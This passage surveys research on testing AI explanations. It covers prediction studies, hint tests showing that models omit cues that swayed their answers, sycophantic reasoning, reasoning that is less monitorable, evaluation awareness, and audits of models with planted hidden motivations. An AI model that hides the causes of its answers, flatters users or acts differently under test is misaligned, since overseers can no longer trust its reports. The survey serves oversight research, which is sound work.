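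The new inputs have to include many that the model gets wrong. Hase and Bansal's income model was right about 83% of people, so a participant who ignored the explanations and always gave the correct answer would have predicted 83% of its outputs. They therefore used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, which lowers that participant's score to 50%. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of bird classifiers, scores naming the bird and predicting the model's output separately, because a participant can name the bird correctly and still fail to foresee the model's mistake. But with the extra errors, the score no longer estimates how well someone would predict the model in ordinary use, where most of its outputs are right.

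The explanation must not reveal the output that participants are asked to predict. LIME's explanations, as Hase and Bansal displayed them, included the model's predicted output, so a participant who saw one for a test input could have copied it. Three earlier studies had used the same inputs for explanation and prediction, but Hase and Bansal showed explanations only for the examples, not for the test inputs.

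Sometimes the simulator has to be shown an explanation of the test input itself, which can give away the output. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes a correction. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can name the output from it alone. The method computes the gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, then averages the two. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 35 points, while the other 20 lower it by 5. The plain gain is 27 points, but the adjusted gain is 15, because both groups count equally. The paper does not treat leakage as a fault in itself, and a good reason for an output will often reveal it.

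The four steps above describe forward simulation, in which participants predict the output for an unrelated new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an edited version of the input. In the second round, they also see an explanation of the original output. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed that participants make the edits themselves. Similarly, *Rules or Weights?* (2026) asks users to change one attribute so that the model's output changes. Hase and Bansal supplied the edits because that was easier to do on a large scale, and made sure that half of them changed the output.

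The choice of edits can determine which explanation performs best. Suppose the lender in the original loan example refuses anyone who scores 60 or more. An applicant with high debt, a missed payment and short job tenure scores 80, and a participant predicts new scores by subtracting the attributions of the factors that change.

| Edit | Model | Prediction from Shapley values | Prediction from one-at-a-time figures |
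|---|---|---|---|
| Debt paid off | 80, refused | 50, approved | 80, refused |
| No debt and no missed payment | 20, approved | 20, approved | 80, refused |

Each attribution leads to one right prediction and one wrong one. A tester would conclude that Shapley values mislead people after using only the first edit, and the opposite after using only the second.

### How well people predict

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students completed 39 tests and made 2,166 predictions about two kinds of model, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. It includes each prediction twice, once under its type of data and once under its type of test.

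| Explanation | Reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype (a similar known case) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary (edits that flip the output) | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| *Accuracy without explanations* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |

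Only the two changes in bold are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance even if no explanation helped anyone, so neither result is secure. The study could also have missed real benefits, since its margins of error were about 8 to 13 points.

In one of the failures, the model had rated a review positive, and the anchor explanation gave a single word, "bittersweet", as the condition. The edited review had "teary" instead. The rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help participants predict that the output would turn negative. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to distinguish what is sufficient for an output from what is necessary, the same distinction that separates sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores.

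Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with more accurate predictions. The students gave the combined explanations some of the highest ratings, although those explanations had no clear effect on prediction accuracy.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations of image classifiers with far more people, 950 in 19 studies. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with four heatmaps, one for each of four possible species, and tried to pick the species the model had chosen. They could not see the species names, and random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

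| Heatmap | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet | 50.4% | 30.0% |

The BagNet figures are surprisingly low. BagNet always chooses the class with the most strongly activated heatmap, so the heatmaps showed participants the answer, but they looked too similar to tell apart. Unlike Hase and Bansal, Kim and colleagues showed explanations of the test input itself. Their task therefore measures whether people can read an output from an explanation, rather than whether they can predict the model's output on other photographs. In a separate task, participants saw one prediction with its GradCAM heatmap and judged whether it was correct. They accepted 67% of the wrong bird classifications.

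Both studies predate the widespread use of chatbots, which can explain their answers in fluent prose. Hong and Roth ran a counterfactual test of such self-explanations in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026). The 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

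The result depended on the type of follow-up question. Accuracy rose by 6 points when the follow-up added background facts to the original, but hardly changed when a language model had written the follow-up freely. When the follow-up reversed an assumption in the original, participants did worse than a coin toss even with the explanation (40%, up from 36% without it).

Participants' written comments help explain this. They predicted well when GPT-4's explanation contained a criterion they could apply to the follow-up, and badly when it dealt with something other than the condition that had changed. Some switched from a right prediction to a wrong one. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe these explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic. If such explanations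 were common, one would expect confidence to rise without much gain in accuracy.

### Language models in place of people

Hong and Roth also gave the test to two language models as judges, and these improved far more than the people did. Averaged over explanations from three models, accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one, which had less room to improve. Part of this gain may have come from the judges guessing more often rather than predicting better, since they could apparently decline to answer. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing. On the questions that people had also answered, the judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time.

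Researchers use language models as simulators because they are cheap and quick. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that one experiment with 24,560 combinations of dataset, model, explanation and other settings cost about $7. Studies with people can also be inexpensive. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for one with 50 participants, and they argue that the real obstacles are the time and expertise needed to design such a study.

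Early evidence for using language models in place of human participants was encouraging. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a user study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions, although some models matched people better than others. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) extended the comparison to 14 models and five user studies, and examines how far agreement with people depends on the model and the task. But according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), language models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in human samples, depending on the model. A tester who relied on such a model could easily report a benefit that human readers would not get.

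ConSim tests concept explanations of text classifiers. The simulator reads a task description, studies examples with the classifier's outputs and explanations, then predicts the outputs for new texts that come without explanations. Three simulators ranked the explanation methods in nearly the same order, but Poché, Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove people would rank them the same way.

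Poché, Jourdan and colleagues repeated the experiments with other simulators in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) and extended them to feature attributions and written rationales. They also tested the simulators with only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. The simulators still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier got half of the test texts wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would have scored 0.5. A simulator that scored 0.7 must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Presumably some texts are ambiguous enough to mislead both models in the same way. Balancing the test set is therefore a weaker safeguard when the simulator is a language model than Hase and Bansal's reasoning suggests.

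Adding explanations changed few predictions. Three of the four simulators improved slightly, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, got worse. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", and another used "scholarship" and "professor", but both methods scored 0.712. The simulators seem to have solved the classification task themselves and made little use of the explanations, though Poché and colleagues say their evidence does not establish that the explanations went unused. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator could not rely as much on its own knowledge.

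ConSim guards against this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so the simulator has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They invented an explanation that only names the predicted class, such as the concept "surgeon" for "Class_0". This explanation contains no information about how the classifier works, but it beat every real concept method because it revealed what the labels stood for. Hiding the class names in the explanations too would not fully solve the problem, since a synonym can also reveal what a label means.

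They recommend five controls:

- Include a larger share of the classifier's errors in the test.
- Add a baseline explanation that only leaks the labels, and check that real explanations beat it.
- Use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report effect sizes as well as significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that a language model cannot solve from what it already knows.

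These simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models now available. A stronger simulator might make better use of explanations, but it would also be better at solving the task without them. None of the five controls shows whether the same explanations would help people, so a claim that they do still requires a study with people.

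### Written reasoning compared with attributions

Simulatability can compare very different kinds of explanation because the test is the same for all of them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared feature attributions with models' own written explanations. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini, acting as the judge in place of human readers, then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage.

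The attributions came from MExGen, which changes parts of a passage and records how the answer changes. Hong and Roth used fixed templates to turn its results into plain sentences, such as one stating that the model relied mainly on a particular sentence. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
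|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Attribution: top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution: top sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Attribution: top words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning was the most helpful, but attributions of whole sentences were much more helpful than explanations that the models wrote after answering. Attributions of single words gave the judge too little context. Rewording the attributions made them more fluent but not more helpful. Step-by-step reasoning does not seem to be more helpful than explanations written afterwards in general, because it had no advantage over them in the January study.

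Some of the gain from reasoning may be leakage. In one example that Hong and Roth present as a success, the follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model's reasoning already included the remark that the passage did not mention that office, so the judge could read the answer from the explanation. Hong and Roth argue that leakage is unlikely to account for the whole gain, because reasoning was also the only type of explanation that consistently improved a small model trained to imitate the original one.

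They also gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on the other two models' answers. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that applied to any model, and the rest was specific to Llama.

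### Predicting a model without knowing how it works

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, go further than Hong and Roth and use prediction to measure faithfulness. Their principle is that people who have read a faithful explanation should be better at predicting the model's outputs in similar cases. To compare easy and hard tests, they divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

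$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{with}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{accuracy}_{\text{without}}}.$$

For the people in Hong and Roth's January study, this is about 5%. Mayne and colleagues used five language models as simulators and found gains of 11% to 37% for self-explanations from 18 models. The 18 models gave yes-or-no judgements about medical, business and ethical cases, and the simulators predicted how each model would judge a similar case.

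They treat a gain of 1 as perfect faithfulness, but this does not follow from their principle. Even if every faithful explanation helps prediction, an unfaithful one may help too. For example, the second loan model ignores missed payments, and if the lender refuses anyone with 60 or more, the decision depends only on debt. As before, half of all applicants have high debt, half have a missed payment, and 90% of those with a missed payment also have high debt. A reader who believes the false explanation "it refuses people with missed payments" will therefore predict the decision correctly for 90% of applicants.

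A counterfactual test can expose this error by changing the missed payment and leaving the debt unchanged. But only one applicant in ten has one of the two problems without the other, so a tester who draws cases at random from real records will seldom include a pair that differs in only one of them. Mayne and colleagues prefer real records because artificial edits can produce nonsense, such as medically inconsistent patients. Real records may, however, make it harder to tell which of two correlated features the model uses.

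Mayne and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the gains arose because any sensible account of a case helps the simulator. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell slightly, from 30–36% to 28–33%. They take the difference of 2 to 4 points as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The comparison also suggests that most of the gain doesn't depend on such knowledge, since other models' explanations produced nearly as large a gain.

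Averages also hide individual failures. All five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading 5% to 15% of the self-explanations, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

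The gains do not appear on every task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of language models' behaviour in realistic transcripts, using five simulators of very different strength. It found that explanations from two ordinary models did not help the simulators. Training the models to explain themselves better helped the weaker simulators but misled the stronger ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

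A low score is also ambiguous, because an accurate explanation will fail the test if the reader cannot follow it, forgets it or could already predict the model's output without it. Some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples during the prediction round. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) avoids the last problem by using a task in which domain knowledge and visual intuition are no help, so participants can beat chance only by learning something about the model's rule. It treats such prediction as a minimum requirement for understanding, and warns that people who meet it do not necessarily make better decisions with the AI's help.

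## Testing explanations of language models

A prediction test measures whether a self-explanation helps a reader, but not whether it gives the real cause of the answer. Testers can check the cause more directly if they plant it themselves or find it by experiment. They can also describe the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it runs, instead of using the model's own account. These descriptions also need testing, because nobody knows in advance which description is right.

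### Hint tests

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question, but answers B when the tester adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The remark changed the answer, so a faithful explanation has to mention it. Researchers call this check a hint test, and the remark a hint or cue.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) made the problem widely known. In one test, the correct option in every example question was A. The models then tended to choose A for the new question too, and wrote reasoning that defended A without mentioning the pattern. The omissions continued in later models trained to reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1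 39%.

*Would this change your answer?*, from August 2026, gives newer figures for two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters. The researchers used general-knowledge questions with cues such as a professor's opinion, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, with the user's own verdict as the cue. They sampled ten answers with each cue and ten without. They counted a cue as decisive if it raised the share of answers agreeing with it by at least 50 percentage points, and as irrelevant if it changed that share by at most 15. They picked answers that agreed with the cue, asked the model why it had given them, and recorded how often the explanation named the cue.

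| Who explains | User's verdict, decisive | User's verdict, irrelevant | Knowledge cue, decisive | Knowledge cue, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained to explain itself | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading Qwen3.5-397B's transcripts | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

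The columns for irrelevant cues matter as much as those for decisive cues. A test that counted only decisive cues would show Qwen3-8B improving from 1% to 84%. But the trained model named the user's verdict almost as often when the verdict had made no difference, so readers couldn't tell from its explanations whether the verdict had mattered. Opus had the same problem on the Reddit posts, where it always attributed its answer to the user's verdict. Only the trained 397B model did better than chance on those posts.

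A model's score on a hint test also depends on how the question is worded. The researchers asked the untrained models directly whether their answer would change without the hint. Qwen3-8B answered yes nearly every time, whether or not the cue was decisive, although it had almost never named a cue when asked for a reason. Qwen3.5-397B answered yes for none of the decisive cues on the Reddit posts and for 19% of those on the knowledge questions.

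### Experiments on real transcripts

A hint is a short, conspicuous remark that the tester chose. In ordinary conversations, nobody knows beforehand what causes a model's response, so the same researchers built a pipeline called CHIVE to look for causes by experiment. They ran it on 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

For one prompt, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, typically treating the first number as the upper limit.

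CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 reads them and flags any unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, and this question stays the same throughout the investigation. An agent then edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and samples 30 new responses to each version, while a separate model uses the question to count how many responses show the behaviour. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's conclusion.

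Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" cut Gemma's errors from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30. With "upper" and "lower", the error rate was still about 57%. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference, which ruled out the surrounding code as the cause. Adding a comment that stated what each parameter did still left the error rate at 73%. Gemma's answers evidently depended more on the names than on the arithmetic. An investigation like this costs about $2.

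The researchers use the measured effects of the edits as ground truth rather than the agent's written conclusions, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by at most 15. The false claims are plausible too, because the agent had thought those edits worth trying.

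Another capable model can judge many of these claims from the transcript alone. Opus 4.8 scored an AUROC of 0.81 on Gemma's claims, meaning that 81% of the time it gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5. An explanation helps Opus only if it raises the score above 0.81.

CHIVE also finds causes that a model's reasoning leaves out. When a user asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. Moving the title from the top of the list to the bottom cut this to 4 in 30, so the reasoning had given the wrong cause. Another user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 its reasoning did not discuss how to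 portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the model wrote the peace-seeking version in only 3 of 30. A hint test would catch either problem only if a tester had already thought of the cause.

### Training models to explain themselves

CHIVE produces thousands of experiments, so the researchers also used them as training data. In one version, the model saw its own transcript and a claim about an edit, and learned to answer yes or no. Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 such examples, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

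The training worked fairly well. On new claims, both models came within 0.03 of Opus's AUROC. They also improved on the hint tests, which the training did not include. Averaged over the two kinds of cue, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 50% to about 76%, and Qwen3.5-397B's from about 55% to 64%.

The improvement does not seem to come from self-knowledge. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same held with the roles reversed. The question is still open, however, because Mayne and colleagues had found that models' own explanations had a small advantage over those of other models, and a separate study of hint tests also found an advantage with the same two models.

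Training on open-ended explanations worked less well. The models learned to reproduce the agent's full reports, which listed the causes of a behaviour, the edits that had revealed them and the resulting rates. The trained models' explanations were the ones that helped weaker simulators but misled stronger ones in the prediction tests. Strong simulators already predicted well from the transcript, so false details often turned their right answers into wrong ones. Weaker simulators had fewer right answers that could be changed in this way.

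The format of the training data may have contributed. Every figure in a report came from an experiment that the model had not run, so the model learned to state precise effects whether or not it had any basis for them. The test is also demanding, because an explanation can be largely right and still not cover the edit being tested. In cases with a single clear trigger, the trained models named that trigger more often than they had before training. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training data and the answer key.

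Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, got better results by training the reasoning that comes before the answer. They also selected reasoning that passed a test rather than reasoning that resembled a report. The model reasons about a question that contains a cue, and a simulator reads the reasoning and predicts the answer the model would give without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, making up to ten attempts to get a correct prediction. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

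Hase and Potts score the result with the geometric mean of two rates:

$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{recall}\times(1-\text{false-alarm rate})}.$$

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detects. The G-mean is zero for a simulator that always gives the same verdict, and it penalises explanations that name the cue indiscriminately. The trained Qwen3-8B's explanations of its Reddit verdicts, with a recall of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 82%, would have a G-mean of 39 out of 100.

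On general-knowledge questions, training raised the G-mean of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by about 35 points. On questions about logical entailment, recall rose from 12% to 87% while the false alarm rate stayed below 3%. A simulator that saw only the model's answers did no better than before, so the improvement came from the reasoning. In one example, a user described eating her husband's last doughnut and suggested that it was no big deal. Before training, the model's reasoning mentioned her opinion but gave only moral grounds for the answer. After training, the reasoning began with arguments that she was in the wrong, followed by the sentence "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

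The gains mostly disappear outside this setting. Hase and Potts also trained models on general variations of a question, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. Simulators became only about 2 points more accurate, and on two of the four datasets this gain came entirely from answers that were easier to predict, not from the reasoning. Training on cues did not help with these variations, and training on the variations did not help with cues. Training on persuading cues also barely helped with dissuading ones, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34 to 72 on persuading cues but only from 53 to 57 on dissuading ones.

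The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Hase and Potts show that a model can learn to report a persuasive remark that changes its answer. Such reports are useful to someone monitoring for flattery or leaked answers, but they probably would not have revealed that *Phineas and Ferb* was at the top of the list.

Newer models may also write down less of the reasoning that leads to their answers. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its report on tests of the model, Anthropic states that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey (2026) cites this finding in *Interpretability team priorities update*. OpenAI has likewise reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that problems are harder to detect by reading it. Neither finding shows that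 the written reasoning is false, but a model that can work out more silently can leave more out of its written reasoning. This is a large part of Lindsey's case for inspecting activations.

### Scoring and steering features

Researchers often start with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's activity. To label a feature, they collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a person or a language model what the passages have in common.

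Testers usually check a feature's label with a small-scale prediction test. Another model reads the label and predicts where the feature will be active in new text. The testers then either correlate the predicted and actual strengths of activation or count how often the model correctly picks out the passages that activate the feature.

A label's score depends heavily on the test passages that don't activate the feature. A label that is too broad can score well if none of these passages are on related topics. Suppose a feature responds only to overdrafts but is labelled "money", and the test contains five passages about overdrafts and five about gardening. A model that uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature gets all ten right. If passages about salaries replace the gardening ones, it gets only five right, because the label fits salaries too.

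Even a perfect score shows only that a label predicts when a feature is active, not what the feature does to the output. To find that out, testers set the feature to zero (ablation) or increase it (steering), then run the rest of the model. If increasing an "overdraft" feature makes the model more likely to write about overdrafts, the label also describes part of the feature's effect. An autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly, so careful testers compare the result with a run in which the activation has passed through the autoencoder unedited.

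Steering thousands of features one by one is slow, so an attribution method that could predict the results would be useful. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, using an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features, then used SHAP and other methods to assign each feature a contribution to the classifier's output. They also steered 116 of the features and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". The table shows rank correlations between the attributions and these changes, with statistically significant values in bold.

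| Attribution | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | **0.26** | −0.05 |
| Classifier's own weights, linear | 0.10 | **0.41** |
| SHAP, neural classifier | **0.28** | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural classifier | **0.28** | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input, neural classifier | 0.20 | −0.03 |

SHAP gave some indication of which features mattered, but almost none of whether they made GPT-2's output more positive or more negative. On the neural classifier, the three attribution methods agreed with each other far more (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so their agreement was again poor evidence of faithfulness.

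These low correlations are better evidence against using an explanation of a classifier as an explanation of the underlying language model than against SHAP's description of the classifiers. SHAP's values were exact for the linear classifier. Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately measured GPT-2's output instead of the classifier's, and a classifier can recognise a positive review from features that have little influence on GPT-2's next word. The significant results are also fragile, since none remained significant after correction when Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on random draws of 20 features.

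Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the features whose activity had changed, with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, SHAP's AUROC was 0.52, close to chance, even though GPT-2's output shifted in the expected direction in 77% of cases. They suggest that a deletion makes small changes to many features, each too slight to detect. An attribution near zero is therefore weak evidence that a feature plays no part.

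### Turning activations into sentences

A feature label is a short phrase that describes one feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes a whole activation in several sentences. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two train together, and the verbaliser is rewarded for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

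The quality of a reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

Here *h* is the original activation, $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies using summaries of the text that came before each activation, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

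A description can score highly and still contain false sentences, because the score applies to the description as a whole. A false sentence doesn't lower the score if it has no effect on the reconstruction, and it may even raise the score. Suppose an activation represents the fact that a text is about a certain dynasty. Naming one of its kings gives the reconstructor a lot of information about the topic, even if the text mentions no king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found errors of this kind, in which the details were wrong but the theme was roughly right. The reward also doesn't require the words to be readable or to have their normal meanings. In practice, the initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far during training keep them readable.

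Steering can test whether a description captures something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the description of its activation already mentioned "rabbit". They changed every rabbit-related word in the description to a mouse-related one, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

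The experiment is good evidence that the model was planning a rhyme about a rabbit. It does not confirm the rest of the description, because the edit changed all the rabbit words at once. The same description included a supposed quotation about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Readers can easily catch such inventions by rereading the prompt, but they have no text against which to check claims about the model's hidden reasoning.

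The most important claims of this kind concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports signs of it in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for conversations with real users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe the model's beliefs. As a check, they rewrote test inputs to be more realistic, and the measure fell as expected. This is reasonable evidence for the measure, but a verbaliser that merely responded to artificial-looking text would show the same pattern.

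The method can also suggest where to look for the cause of a problem. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

However, the CHIVE researchers doubt that the tool was needed to think of such causes. They described the behaviour in this case and three others to two older Claude models, and asked each model ten times per case for its five best guesses at the cause. In all four cases, each model included the published cause among its first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts. If causes like these are easy to guess, establishing which guess is right is harder and more valuable.

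### Audits with planted behaviours

An audit experiment tests whether a tool helps with an investigation, rather than whether its explanations are faithful. The testers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then ask an auditor, often another AI system, to find it with or without the tool. The testers know what the auditor should find because they planted it, as with the hospital tags on the X-rays.

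Anthropic tested auditors on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of strange habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. All of these habits came from one hidden motivation, which the auditors had to identify to succeed. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. In earlier experiments, interpretability tools had helped mainly by leading auditors to the training data that caused the behaviour, but the auditors in this test had no access to that data.

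A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, because narrow training tends to leave traces unrelated to the current prompt. If testers train a model to keep a secret word, for instance, an auditor can look for concepts that are active just before the model responds but absent from the conversation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use such traces by comparing each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. They report that an auditor can use individual neurons to help find hidden behaviours without training an autoencoder. But this comparison needs a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared, which may not exist for ordinary mistakes like Gemma's misreading of randomNum.

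*Would this change your answer?* tested natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. All three tools had already helped auditors find planted behaviours, but this study used behaviours that nobody had planted. A predictor read a transcript from Gemma and judged whether an edit would change Gemma's behaviour. It could query one tool up to five times. The table shows AUROC for three predictors.

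| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The result was the same with more queries, with Qwen3-8B as the target, and after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings.

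This is partly because the tools describe what is present but seldom what causes what. In 479 cases where an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only three. The descriptions also tended to make Opus predict that an edit would have no effect, so Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that made no difference but fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

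In one failure, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform. Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would not matter, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

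Predictors in the test could not steer the model or edit the prompt, because that would amount to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. In practice, investigators can do both, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such checks in their own case studies. The negative result matters most, and the tools' errors are hardest to detect, where no clean experiment is possible, for example when investigators want to know whether a model behaved well because of an unspoken suspicion that it was being tested.

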